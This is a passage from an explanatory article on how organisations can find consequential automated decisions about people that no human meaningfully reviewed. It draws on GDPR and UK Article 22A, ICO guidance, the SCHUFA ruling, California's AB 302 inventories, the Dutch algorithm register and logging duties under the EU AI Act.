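# Finding automated decisions that affect people and that no person has reviewed

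## What is an automated decision without human review?

An automated decision without human review is one that takes effect on somebody before anyone with the power to change it has examined that person's case. Organisations use software to help decide who gets a job interview, a loan, a benefit payment or an account. Sometimes a person studies the software's output and then makes up their own mind, but in other cases the output takes effect automatically or a person approves it without looking. Data protection law in the EU and the UK gives people particular rights over unreviewed decisions that matter enough to them, so an organisation needs to identify which of its decisions are unreviewed, which is harder than it sounds.

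### A rejected job application

*Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026), a page from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes a common sequence. An applicant submits a CV or answers a chatbot's questions. The employer's system looks for certain words, skills or qualifications and may turn what it finds into a score. Applicants with high scores may go forward to the hiring manager. If the score falls below a set threshold, the system may reject the application before any recruiter can review it.

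Suppose the threshold is 60 and an applicant scores 54. Between the CV and the rejection email, a person could have stepped in at four points:

1. Before scoring, by checking that the software had read the CV correctly.
2. After scoring, by reading the CV next to the score and asking whether 54 was a fair result.
3. After the comparison with the threshold, by going through the proposed rejections before the system sent any emails.
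4. After the email, by looking again because the applicant complained.

Before the applicant applied, people had also chosen the number 60 and decided which skills earn points. Under the ICO's current draft guidance, neither that design work nor mere data entry counts as taking part in the decision. A review after a complaint comes too late because the rejection has already taken effect. Human involvement therefore counts only at the two points in the middle, and only if the person there actually carries out a review.

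The complaint stage causes a lot of confusion because it is also called human review. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the London Office of Technology and Innovation (LOTI) with the law firm Shoosmiths, separates two roles of human review. It helps determine whether a decision is solely automated, and it is also a compliance task under data protection law. An employer that handles appeals well may be doing the compliance task well, but its original rejections are still automated.

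### The legal definitions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing ..." if it "produces legal effects" for them or "similarly significantly affects" them. *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), quotes the full wording and the recital that accompanies it. The recital gives two standard examples, the automatic refusal of an online credit application and e-recruiting without any human intervention.

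The UK has since rewritten its version. Under Article 22A, in the UK GDPR chapter *Rights of the data subject*, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision", and "significant" if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on the person. Unlike the EU text, which leaves "solely" undefined, the UK text requires human involvement to be meaningful, so a person's name on a form is not enough to take a decision outside the definition.

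Neither text defines "decision". The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) (ADM is automated decision-making) interprets the word broadly, as a conclusion or outcome, reached after consideration or analysis, that may influence what somebody does next or engage a person's rights. A decision has a legal effect if it affects a person's legal status or rights, such as by granting or refusing a benefit, a visa or a licence, or by imposing a tax bill or a fine. It has a similarly significant effect if it has an equivalent impact on someone's circumstances, behaviour, opportunities or choices. The areas the ICO lists for consideration include credit, insurance, recruitment, medical treatment, exam grades, housing and dynamic pricing. A video service's recommendations are usually not significant enough to count.

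A consequential decision is one with a legal or similarly significant effect on a person. Under the general rules, approvals count as well as refusals, but for UK law enforcement bodies the *Data Protection Act 2018* (2018) covers only "adverse" effects.

How much an automated decision affects someone can depend on the context. The ICO gives the example of a bank automatically freezing an account after a fraud alert, which can disrupt much else in the customer's life. When the same decision seriously affects some people and barely affects others, the ICO wants the organisation to apply the legal safeguards to everyone, unless the organisation is confident that it can separate the two groups accurately.

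### What makes human involvement meaningful

The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), the source of the ICO's definitions above, gives the fullest account of human involvement. It is still a draft, though organisations already quote it as if it were settled. The ICO (2026) consulted on it from 31 March to 29 May, and the ICO's list of guidance in development gives "Winter 2026" for the final version. In mid-November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The criteria could therefore change in detail, though the ICO has long held that a token gesture does not count as human involvement.

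According to the draft, the person involved should:

- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter it;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The ICO calls this list non-exhaustive and expects the reviewer to meet it for every decision about a person. Ad hoc spot checks are not enough, because a team that checks one rejection in twenty leaves the other nineteen unreviewed. The reviewer must also be involved before the organisation applies the decision, and the organisation should keep a record of what the reviewer did.

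The list leaves out time, but its requirements can't be met without it, since nobody can weigh the data behind a decision in two seconds. A working definition of meaningful human involvement is review by someone with the authority, information, competence and time to change the outcome before it takes effect.

Article 22A also requires considering the extent to which the organisation reached the decision through profiling. Profiling means the automated use of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability, health or performance at work. The ICO is concerned that profiles are often so complex that a reviewer struggles to explain or challenge them. For example, a manager who sees only a score of "54" has very little basis for disagreeing with it. Under Article 22D, the Secretary of State may make regulations declaring that particular cases do, or do not, have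 meaningful human involvement.

### Four arrangements

In practice, organisations combine people and software in four main ways, and the same rejection email can come out of any of them.

In the simplest arrangement, no person is involved. The system scores the application, compares the score with the threshold and sends the email. In an example from the ICO, an algorithm sets a factory worker's pay rate for each shift based on predicted productivity, and nobody reviews or adjusts the result. This may be common in recruitment. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of its March 2026 recruitment report, cites a survey of 1,000 UK human resources and talent professionals in which 37% reported automating rejections entirely. The survey came from Zinc, a company that sells background checks, so the figure is a rough indication at best.

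In other processes, a person sees only some of the cases. For example, a hiring manager may interview everyone who passes an automated sift but never see anyone who fails it. A person then decides whom to hire, but nobody reviews the rejections made at the sift. Credit can work the same way. In one ICO example, a bank's system sets credit limits in real time, and a person looks at a case only if the customer challenges the decision. The question of human review therefore has to be asked about each decision, because the answer can differ within a single process.

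Nominal review is a recorded human approval that involved no real examination of the case. The ICO describes an employer whose tool marks candidates red, amber or green and gives the manager a copy of their answers. The manager was trained to review all the scores, but in practice concentrates on the greens, looks at some of the ambers, and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated even though a human clicked the button.

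Finally, a person may decide with the system's advice. In the ICO's contrasting example, the tool ranks candidates, and a recruiter reviews all the scores, profiles and interview responses, consults other material such as CVs, and makes the final decision on each candidate. A person can also make a decision that automated data prompted. If a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and the HR manager reviews the data and chooses to issue a warning, the manager has made the decision.

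It is hard to distinguish a person who approves a tool's output without examining it from one who treats the output as advice and then decides, because both can leave the same record in a database. Most of the employers the ICO spoke to described their tools as decision support, but the evidence it saw indicated that in practice they were making solely automated decisions. The ICO's full report, *Recruitment rewired*, is based on voluntary conversations with over 30 employers rather than an audit, so it can't be used to estimate how widespread the problem is. However, employers who volunteer to talk to a regulator are probably not the most careless, so I expect a random sample would look no better.

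### Simple rules, spreadsheets and scores

An automated decision doesn't have to involve AI. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) states that a system needs no complex algorithm to come within the rules. The regulator's older *Rights related to automated decision making including profiling* gives the example of a recruitment aptitude test that uses "pre-programmed algorithms and criteria". A housing office is also evaluating people if it uses a spreadsheet that awards points for income, arrears and past tenancies, and marks everyone with fewer than 40 points as refused. Many uses of AI fall outside the rules. For example, using a chatbot to summarise a meeting will rarely have a significant effect on anyone.

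The draft guidance makes one exception. When a human sets a simple rule and the system merely applies it, the ICO considers that the human made the decision. For example, a shop may decide in advance which payment cards to accept. Lawyers at Covington, writing on Inside Privacy, interpret this as putting such systems entirely out of scope.

It is unclear how far the exception extends. A human also set the threshold of 60, but the system applies it to a score it calculated by evaluating the applicant, so the rejection counts as a decision. A form that rejects everyone who ticks "no driving licence" for a driving job looks much more like the payment cards. Still, both systems reject the applicant, and the EU's Article 22 contains no express exception of this kind. Anyone searching an organisation for unreviewed decisions would do better to collect the rule-based refusals too and determine their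 legal status later.

A different difficulty arises when one organisation produces the score and another acts on it. This was the issue in *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually called the SCHUFA case after the German credit agency involved. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and erase some of it. SCHUFA told her the score and broadly how it was calculated but, citing trade secrecy, refused to disclose which elements went into the calculation or how they were weighted. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

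The referring court in Wiesbaden pointed out that if that argument held, the agency would owe the woman no explanation because it had decided nothing, and the lender could not give her one because it did not have the information. The dispute was over whether a score is a decision at all. Nobody disputed that a credit refusal is the type of decision Article 22 covers, or that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically (commentary on Verfassungsblog, 2023).

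The CJEU held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision. In the passage quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, the Court saw a risk of circumvention if the score counted only as a preparatory act, and relied on the finding that a low score leads to refusal "in almost all cases". According to the Court's press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), scoring is an automated decision if clients give the score a "determining role" in granting credit. The GDPR prohibits such decisions unless an exception applies, and the Court left it to the Wiesbaden judges to assess whether German law contained a valid one.

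The ruling depends on how lenders act on the score. If a bank regularly lent to low scorers after looking into their circumstances, the same score would only be advice. A contract or product brochure that calls a score "advisory" is therefore weak evidence that it is, and somebody has to check how often the decision follows the score.

### Three things to establish, and the records that help

An organisation looking for these decisions has to establish that a decision was made, that it was consequential, and that nobody reviewed it. A change of status in a database or a letter to the applicant shows that a decision was made. Whether it was consequential depends on what happened to the person. The lack of review is harder to prove because the organisation has to show that something did not happen, and a missing note may only mean that a careful reviewer did not write one.

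The ICO advises considering its three questions together, because an organisation that misidentifies the decision can easily misjudge whether a person was involved in it. For example, an employer that treats the final job offer as the decision will see that a manager made it and look no further. It won't check whether anyone reviewed the separate decision, weeks earlier, to reject another applicant at the sift.

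Much of the evidence comes from records that computer systems already produce. A log lists what a program did, when, and under which login. Telemetry is all the data that running systems emit about their own activity. It includes logs, traces (which follow a single request from one system to the next) and records of network connections. Connection records can reveal, for instance, that a recruitment database sends every CV to an outside scoring company. A service account is a login for software rather than for a person.

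If the log shows that the application from the applicant with 54 points arrived at 02:14:03, and that a service account changed its status to "rejected" at 02:14:07 without any employee's login having opened the file, it is very unlikely that a person reviewed it. If the change instead came at 10:31 under a recruiter's own login, together with 200 other rejections in the same minute, the recruiter almost certainly did not review the application, even though the record carries their name. A service account's login does not rule out human review either, because some systems use a service account to save a choice that a recruiter made carefully on another screen.

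## Why do policies and self-declared inventories miss these decisions?

Few organisations start with their logs. Most start with documents, usually an inventory and a policy that tells staff to review certain decisions. An inventory is a list of the organisation's automated systems, normally compiled from what each department declares, so it contains only the systems that somebody noticed, judged to meet a definition and chose to declare. A system that is in use but missing from the list is an undeclared system. California is an unusually clear example of this problem, because its state agencies gave very different answers to much the same survey in two successive rounds.

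### California's first answer

California's Assembly Bill 302 (AB 302), signed in October 2023, requires the California Department of Technology to report every year on the "high-risk automated decision systems" that state agencies use, buy, develop or propose. Under the definitions on the department's *Frequently Asked Questions* page, an automated decision system derives from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI. It issues a simplified output, such as a score or a recommendation, that assists or replaces human judgement and materially affects people. It is high-risk if the decisions have a legal or similarly significant effect, for example on housing, education, employment, credit, health care or criminal justice.

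Because the definition includes systems that only assist, an agency can't leave one out on the grounds that its staff make the final decision. This makes AB 302 an easier test than asking which decisions nobody reviewed, because agencies only had to recognise that they used such a tool. The department's worked examples include an AI system that recommends approving or denying benefits and a tool that ranks CVs. The page refers agencies to their own lawyers for help interpreting the law.

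According to the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025), the report on the first round, the department emailed instructions to information officers at 204 agencies, put the definition on the form and sent weekly reminders. It received 198 replies (97%), and no agency declared a high-risk system. The department wrote in its summary that the inventory "revealed no high-risk ADS being used by State agencies" (ADS is automated decision system), although it had established only that no agency had declared one.

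The missing replies from six agencies can't explain the count of zero. Those agencies included two university campuses, the Secretary of State and a summer arts school, while the prison department, the unemployment benefits agency and most of the California State University (CSU) did reply.

Some of the missing systems were already public knowledge. KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI*, a story by the news organisation CalMatters, notes that the prison department had itself reported using software to predict how people would behave after release. The department had used one such tool, COMPAS, for at least a decade. The unemployment agency had used a fraud detection system that paused benefits for 600,000 people between Christmas and New Year in 2020, a figure CalMatters took from the state's Legislative Analyst's Office.

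### California's second answer

The California Department of Technology published the second report, *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory*, in June 2026. The department surveyed 182 agencies, fewer than before mainly because CSU answered once instead of campus by campus. It received 175 surveys and excused the other seven agencies. Four were covered by another agency's answer, one was no longer active, one was not a state agency, and the State Compensation Insurance Fund, which insures employers against workplace injuries, cited a legal exemption.

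Four agencies declared eight systems between them. One was still in development (a tool that checks whether cannabis packaging might appeal to children) and one was a discontinued trial at a CSU campus, where a customised GPT helped identify job applicants who met the minimum qualifications. The other six were in use:

| System | Agency | What it does | Human involvement, as the agency describes it |
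|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Corrections and Rehabilitation | Assesses prisoners' needs and recommends a rehabilitation plan | Staff can override the suggested services |
| California Static Risk Assessment (CSRA) | Corrections and Rehabilitation | Scores the risk of a felony arrest within three years of release | The department cannot change automated scores |
| Parole Violation and Disposition Tracking System | Corrections and Rehabilitation | Recommends responses to parole violations, and whether to end someone's parole | Agents can override, with reasons |
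| Proctorio | CSU | Flags possible cheating in remote exams | Students can appeal |
| Turnitin's AI detector | CSU | Estimates whether AI wrote a student's work | University practice requires review before disciplinary action |
| Thomson Reuters UI Fraud Detect | Employment Development Department | Sorts unemployment claims by fraud risk | "All ADS output is human reviewed" |

State regulations require the prison department to use COMPAS and the CSRA, and the parole violation tool is also mandatory, so the department didn't need a technical search to find them. The report doesn't explain why the department left them out of the first round, but someone must have misread the definition or filled in the form carelessly.

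KPBS reports that the technology department credits the longer list to a more thorough evaluation, which included meeting agencies and asking about their systems. The department sensibly asked whether the relevant features were switched on, whether the system materially affected people, and whether staff acted immediately on a simple output or used it within a fuller review.

The California Department of Technology report describes interviews only with agencies that had already declared a high-risk system, and none with the 165 agencies that declared nothing. Agencies could also declare a system after the deadline. The department explains that California has a "federated governance model", in which each agency makes its own determinations. The six systems should therefore be taken as a minimum.

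Checking only the positive answers works well for removing systems that don't belong. Six agencies declared seven further systems and then withdrew them, each with a short written reason, and the technology department agreed every time. Most of the withdrawals look right. Two of the systems were traffic research tools at the transport department, and one was cybersecurity software. The others were an AI tool for analysing bills, the California Science Center's Avigilon security system, a data analytics system at the Department of Rehabilitation and a funding portal at the health care access department.

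The agency's stated reason for withdrawing the funding portal was that the portal does not use machine learning, statistical modelling, AI or data analytics to determine eligibility. That is a valid reason under AB 302, and the agency added that the portal has no material impact on natural persons. But a portal that refused applicants under fixed rules would meet the same exclusion, even if no employee ever saw the refusals. The Department of Rehabilitation similarly relied on an exclusion for compilations of data.

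### A score nobody can change, and a review nobody counted

The CSRA gives each prisoner a score from 1 to 5, calculated from facts such as age, gender and past convictions. A score of 5 makes a prisoner ineligible for the Male and Female Community Reentry Programs and, after release, places them under "High Control" parole supervision. A prisoner who wants to dispute an automated score has to appeal to the county that reported the criminal history, because the prison department says it "cannot change automated CSRA scores".

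A county may be able to correct a record that lists a conviction that never happened. This does not help a prisoner whose record is accurate but who has good reasons, such as a long illness, to be considered a lower risk than the score suggests. Meaningful human involvement requires, among other things, someone with the authority to change the score, and the department has described no one who could do so for that prisoner. Whether the exclusion from the programmes is solely automated also depends on whether staff can ever admit someone who scores 5. No such discretion is described in the entry.

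If staff calculate the score by hand instead, the prisoner can use the department's ordinary appeal process. Two prisoners with the same score can therefore have different remedies, depending on whether software or an employee calculated it. The parole system also uses the score to make recommendations. An agent can reject a recommendation to keep somebody on parole, but doing so doesn't change the score of 5 that contributed to it.

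The unemployment agency says that all output is "human reviewed", but its entry in the California Department of Technology report doesn't specify who reviews it, whether they do so before the agency delays a payment, how long they spend on each claim or how often they disagree with the software. The phrase could describe an investigator who phones the claimant or a clerk who clicks through a list. The report places it under the heading for contesting decisions, next to the rights to send in documents and to appeal to a judge.

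None of the entries includes the number of people the system scored, the number of decisions that followed or the number that staff changed. At least one of these numbers should be easy to obtain, because the prison department already produces a report on how often parole agents depart from the violation tool's recommendations, which it uses to monitor whether agents adhere to the tool. The department could use this report to publish an override rate (the share of automated recommendations that human reviewers change), but legislators were given the report's name and not its figures.

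Lawmakers had also recently rejected a stricter bill, SB 1248, which would have prohibited state employees from using an automated system as the sole basis for a decision. KPBS notes that it died in the appropriations process the month before the second report. Enforcing it would have required the information that the inventory lacks.

### Employers who thought their tools only gave advice

The employers who talked to the ICO between March 2025 and January 2026 had no inventory form to fill in, but many misclassified their systems in a similar way. According to the ICO, they argued that their tools were decision support because hiring managers had to review applicants' scores, usually on a dashboard, and select by hand who went through to the next stage. They concluded from this that the managers were making the decisions.

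The ICO then looked for evidence that managers did more than follow the scores when they had many applications, and employers could not consistently provide it. It often saw signs that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. Managers are under pressure to skip these candidates because reviewing every application takes so long. In an example from the ICO's *Key findings*, a company receives around 10,000 applications for 100 early-career roles. Spending three minutes on each would take 500 hours, and employers buy the tool mainly to save that time.

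Because these employers didn't think they were making solely automated decisions, they had not put in place the safeguards the law requires for such decisions, and their privacy notices did not properly explain the automation. Not all of them had completed a full data protection impact assessment, which identifies risks to people before an organisation starts processing their data. Many of the assessments the ICO read were missing required content. An auditor who compared these documents with each other might have found them quite consistent, because they were all based on the same misclassification.

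The ICO relied on volunteers and named no employers or tools. It studied processes rather than outcomes, so it did not count how many applicants were affected. The results are still good evidence that employers can misdescribe their own hiring process in good faith.

The ICO also does not count some automatic rejections as "decisions". Employers often begin with yes-or-no "kill questions", such as whether the applicant has the right to work in the UK or holds a required qualification. The ICO excludes the resulting rejections because it treats these questions as fixed rules, and the driving licence form discussed earlier would probably be excluded too. An employer's inventory could therefore be complete by the ICO's standard and still omit the stage where software rejects the most applicants.

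National statistics have the same problem. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites a government survey in which 1% of UK businesses handling digital personal data, and 10% of large firms, reported automated decision-making in 2024. The ICO observes that many organisations call their systems "decision support" instead, and infers that real use is low because those systems keep some human involvement.

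The ICO's recruitment work, published the same month, gives good reason to doubt that inference. If most employers in one group wrongly considered their tools to be decision support, the 1% may mostly measure how many businesses describe what they do as automated decision-making. The same weakness affects another survey in the assessment, in which 84% of organisations using AI said they check its outputs and 2% reported no oversight.

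### The Dutch register

For *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 government organisations which AI systems they used, were testing or had tried in the past five years. They declared 433 systems, of which only 22 (5%) appeared in the country's public Algorithm Register.

The 5% is not a compliance rate, because the government did not require every system to be registered. Only 120 of the systems were in use, and about two-thirds served mainly internal purposes such as transcribing speech. The 433 is also a self-declared figure. In the full Dutch text, Algemene Rekenkamer's *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024), the auditor states that it did not check whether the answers were correct or complete. It also left out rule-based systems, even though its own example of one is a decision tree that determines whether somebody is entitled to a benefit.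 The comparison shows that the register was a poor guide to what organisations would report when an auditor asked, but not how many systems went unreported.

The Algorithm Register grew by 40%, from 1,034 published descriptions in July 2025 to 1,450 in June 2026 (Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026)). Amsterdam had published 69 of these and Utrecht 45, while many other municipalities had published none. In July 2025, the Dutch data protection authority reported that more than half of municipalities had not registered any algorithms, and it called for mandatory registration (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Algoritmeregistratie in Nederland moet beter* (2025)). A municipality with no entries may use no algorithms or may not have declared them, and residents have no way to tell which.

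Large agencies have fallen behind too. A Finance Ministry letter on Officiële bekendmakingen, the government's official publications site, reports that the tax administration had 84 algorithms in the category below high-risk AI. It had dealt with 39 of them, grouping some together to publish 35 entries. The benefits agency, Dienst Toeslagen, was due to register its algorithms in 2026.

On 5 December 2026, Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026) reported that an algorithm used by Dienst Toeslagen, the Dutch benefits agency, was still missing from the national register after four years in use. The article came from a news agency and was based on reporting in the newspaper de Volkskrant. The algorithm identifies parents who may have to repay a lot of childcare benefit, so that Dienst Toeslagen can offer them help. It doesn't refuse anybody anything, but the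 Court of Audit had worried that staff who investigate abuse could read the notes from conversations with these parents. The Court had published its criticism in May 2025, which shows that an algorithm can be missing from the register even when the national auditor knows about it.

Even a published register entry may reveal little. Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026), an article on a news site for Dutch municipalities, summarises two studies by the government's internal audit service. The auditors examined 37 entries from ten national organisations. The administrative fields were nearly always correct, but the field for impact tests was empty in two-thirds of the entries, and outsiders could not understand a third of the entries. Under "considerations", organisations listed almost only advantages.

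### The British records

UK central government has a comparable scheme, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which covers tools that significantly influence decisions with a public effect or that interact directly with the public. *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), a post on the government's Data in government blog, counted 59 published records in May 2025, 53 of them from the previous twelve months. The total had passed 100 by November 2025, according to the ICO, and reached 125 by April 2026.

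The April figure comes from *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, which also reports that the government met its target for the end of 2025. The target was to publish records of all in-scope tools identified in government departments as of March 2025, excluding the departments' associated public bodies. Because the target covered only identified tools, a department could meet it without publishing a record for a tool it had failed to notice.

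In February 2026, an MP asked whether the government maintains a register of AI systems. In a written parliamentary answer, *Government Departments*, the minister Ian Murray (2026) pointed to these records and their phased rollout. The records are useful for learning about the tools they cover, but they aren't a count of the tools in use. We can't tell from their growth from 59 to 125 what share is still missing, because nobody has an independent total to compare it with.

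### How the gap arises

A written policy doesn't change what people do when it is 4pm and they have 300 applications left. In the ICO's example of red, amber and green scores, the employer had trained its manager to review every candidate, so anyone inspecting the training material would have found nothing wrong. Similarly, university practice may require someone to review every flagged essay, but CSU's entry for Turnitin contains no evidence of how instructors do it. In the Uber case, which concerned drivers who lost their accounts, Dutch judges had to look beyond the company's description of its own process.

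Inventories also miss these decisions because they list systems rather than decisions, and one system can be involved in many decisions. The CSRA has a single entry but affects priority for education, eligibility for the reentry programmes and the level of parole supervision. Staff might exercise real judgement over one of these and none over another. Similarly, an employer can carefully review a hiring tool's invitations but not its rejections. If the inventory has one box for human review, the employer will tick it even though no person reviewed the rejections.

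The organisation that runs a system usually also decides whether it meets the definition. The Algemene Rekenkamer found that three Dutch organisations had classified fingerprint-matching systems differently, as minimal, limited and high risk. Some of this variation may be legitimate, since the EU's categories depend on a system's purpose. But several organisations told the auditor that their classifications were provisional, and one had put its relatively simple AI in the minimal category for the time being.

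Lists of examples can also mislead people. AB 302 names six areas of life, but it introduces them with "including", so other areas count too. The unemployment agency had to add its own category, and an agency that read the list as complete could reasonably have considered only those six.

Sometimes an organisation doesn't know it has anything to classify. Of the 287 Dutch systems in use or on trial, organisations had bought 83 from outside suppliers, sometimes as part of other software. One organisation told the auditor that ordinary IT systems increasingly contain AI, so there was a real chance of acquiring it unknowingly. Two years later, half the organisations in the internal audit still had no process for registering algorithms they had bought, and two of them called this a blind spot (Gemeente.nu). It was also not always clear whether the developer or the user of an algorithm should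 register it, so each could easily leave it to the other.

Even an accurate inventory entry can become wrong if the system's settings or the way people use it change. The California Science Center withdrew its security system from the inventory partly because the automated features were switched off and it had no plans to enable them. That reason was good at the time, but it would no longer hold if someone switched them on. Suppose an employer approves a hiring tool that ranks applicants, and in a busy month a recruiter sets it to automatically reject anyone who scores below 60. The supplier, contract and inventory entry stay the same, and the next annual survey may be eleven months away. The same problem can arise without a change of settings if managers gradually stop opening low-scoring applications.

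Finally, declaring a system creates work. Under the EU's AI Act, high-risk systems have to meet strict requirements, while minimal-risk systems have no further obligations. The Netherlands Court of Audit concluded that this gives organisations an incentive to classify their systems as low risk. Organisations had classified 155 of the 287 current systems as minimal risk and 30 as high risk. These numbers don't prove that the incentive influenced anyone, because most of the systems were for internal tasks. But an organisation that can't decide between two categories still has a practical reason to choose the lower one.

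Organisations do sometimes declare too much, as the seven withdrawn systems in California show, but the follow-up there was much better suited to finding excessive declarations than missing ones. An agency had to answer questions and attend a meeting if it declared a system, but only had to return the form if it declared nothing.

### The case for documents

Even so, a defender of policies and inventories could argue that nobody can find the gaps without them. Logs don't record who is responsible for a decision, which decisions count as consequential or what a reviewer was supposed to do. If the system rejected an application before any employee opened it, that is a discrepancy only if somebody had promised that an employee would open it first.

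Good evidence supports this reply. The Netherlands Court of Audit had to develop a written framework in 2021 before it could test government algorithms, because the government had no set of basic requirements for them. It then applied the framework to nine algorithms and found that six did not meet the requirements (*Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements*, 2022). The framework gave the auditors something definite to check the algorithms against, although it didn't establish that the algorithms worked properly. Similarly, the ICO compared employers' instructions to managers with what managers were likely to be doing.

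California's inventory was useful even when it was wrong. The answer of zero was specific enough for journalists to compare it with systems they already knew about. In the second round, the prison department's own entry showed that the department can't change automated scores, a fact that would be much harder to find if the legislature had never asked.

Documents also determine who has to act. One organisation in the Dutch internal audit assigns responsibilities for each algorithm, rather than only for the organisation as a whole. Gemeente.nu reports that this takes more effort but brings accountability closer to the people doing the work. Six of the eight organisations in the companion study had been largely unaware of the government's general framework for algorithms, and staff who build and manage algorithms found it too complex. The framework was mostly not applied in practice, so writing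 more guidance alone would be unlikely to help.

The reply is right that documents are necessary, but it only supports using them as claims to test. A fair test of the unemployment agency's statement that "All ADS output is human reviewed" would be to take every benefit claim the system flagged in one week and check whether an employee opened each file before the agency held up the payment. Other technical searches can look for systems that no document mentions. An inventory would make it easier both to test such statements and to find undocumented systems if each entry named the decision, the person responsible for reviewing it, when they do so, and how many cases they reviewed and changed in the past year.

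## What do laws require organisations to know and record?

None of the main laws on automated decisions requires an organisation to list the decisions that nobody reviewed. But they do require organisations to do things like explain a particular result or arrange a human review, which they can't do properly without knowing which decisions those are. The evidence about individual decisions that an organisation needs in order to comply varies between laws, partly because the laws begin to apply at different degrees of automation.

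| Law | What triggers it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A decision "based solely on automated processing" | Since May 2018 |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | "No meaningful human involvement" in the decision | Since 5 February 2026 |
| EU AI Act | A high-risk system, even if a person reviews every output | From 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit |
| California privacy regulations | Using an output to "substantially replace" human decision-making | From 1 January 2027 |
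| California SB 947 | Relying "solely" or "primarily" on an output to discipline or dismiss an employee | From 1 July 2027 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | An output that "materially influences" a decision | Decisions made from 1 January 2027 |

### The GDPR

Article 22 prohibits making a consequential decision about a person solely by automated means unless the decision is necessary for a contract with them, a law authorises it, or they have explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. It therefore has to know, for each type of decision, whether anyone takes part and which exception applies.

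Articles 13 and 14 list what an organisation must tell people when it obtains their data, and Article 15 lists what it must tell them if they ask. For Article 22 decisions, both lists include the fact that the decision is automated, "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences.

The explanation has to fit the individual case. A mobile phone company refused a woman in Austria a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. In 2025 the CJEU held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. An employer needs the inputs, the result and the scoring rules in use at the time of the decision to give a rejected applicant that kind of explanation.

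The GDPR sets no fixed period for keeping such records. Organisations must be able to show that they complied, but they must not keep personal data for longer than they need it, so each has to choose a period and justify it. The Dutch authority fined Uber almost €825 million for failing to inform people as Article 13 requires, and for breaching Article 22, according to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

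### The UK

Organisations in the UK no longer need one of the three exceptions for most solely automated decisions. The government's guidance on the change, *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, calls the new framework "more permissive". But an organisation must tell people about significant decisions about them, and let them make representations, challenge the decision and obtain human intervention.

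These safeguards apply only if the decision had no meaningful human involvement, so the organisation still has to identify which of its decisions had none. It also needs to know what data went into each decision, because Article 22B keeps stricter conditions for those based even partly on special category data, such as information about health or ethnicity. If a CV mentions a year off for cancer treatment and the scoring software uses that fact, the employer may need the applicant's explicit consent. Without a record of the inputs, the employer can't tell whether it needs that consent.

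Police forces and other law enforcement bodies have similar duties, but they can withhold the safeguards for limited reasons, such as protecting national security. They must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. A body that uses this exemption needs evidence of both the original decision and the reconsideration.

People can still request their personal data, but the Act requires organisations to make only "reasonable and proportionate searches" for it. A job applicant may therefore never receive data that the employer has spread across several suppliers' systems.

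### The EU AI Act

The AI Act regulates systems rather than decisions. Its list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates. An employer usually can't avoid the rules by adding a human reviewer.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must make it possible to identify risks and major changes to the system, and to monitor how it operates once deployed. Articles 19 and 26 require the provider (usually the company that built the system) and the deployer to keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law sets a different period. If an applicant is rejected in January and complains in September, the employer could already have deleted the log without breaching that minimum.

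Separately, Article 14 of the Act requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The design must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also tell people when they use an Annex III system to make, or help make, decisions about them.

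Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Those logs must identify the people who verified the result. A hiring tool's log could therefore record every score and software error without showing whether a recruiter read an application.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them with Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the AI Omnibus or Digital Omnibus on AI. The National Law Review reports that the regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products, such as medical devices. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) says the delay covers deployers as well as providers and gives the EU's standards bodies time to publish technical standards.

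Under Article 111, a system already on the market before the relevant date generally comes under the high-risk rules only if its design later changes significantly. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the Omnibus also clarified the scope of this grace period. An employer that wants to rely on the grace period will need proof of when the supplier released the tool and what has changed since, which is another reason to keep version histories.

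### California's privacy regulations

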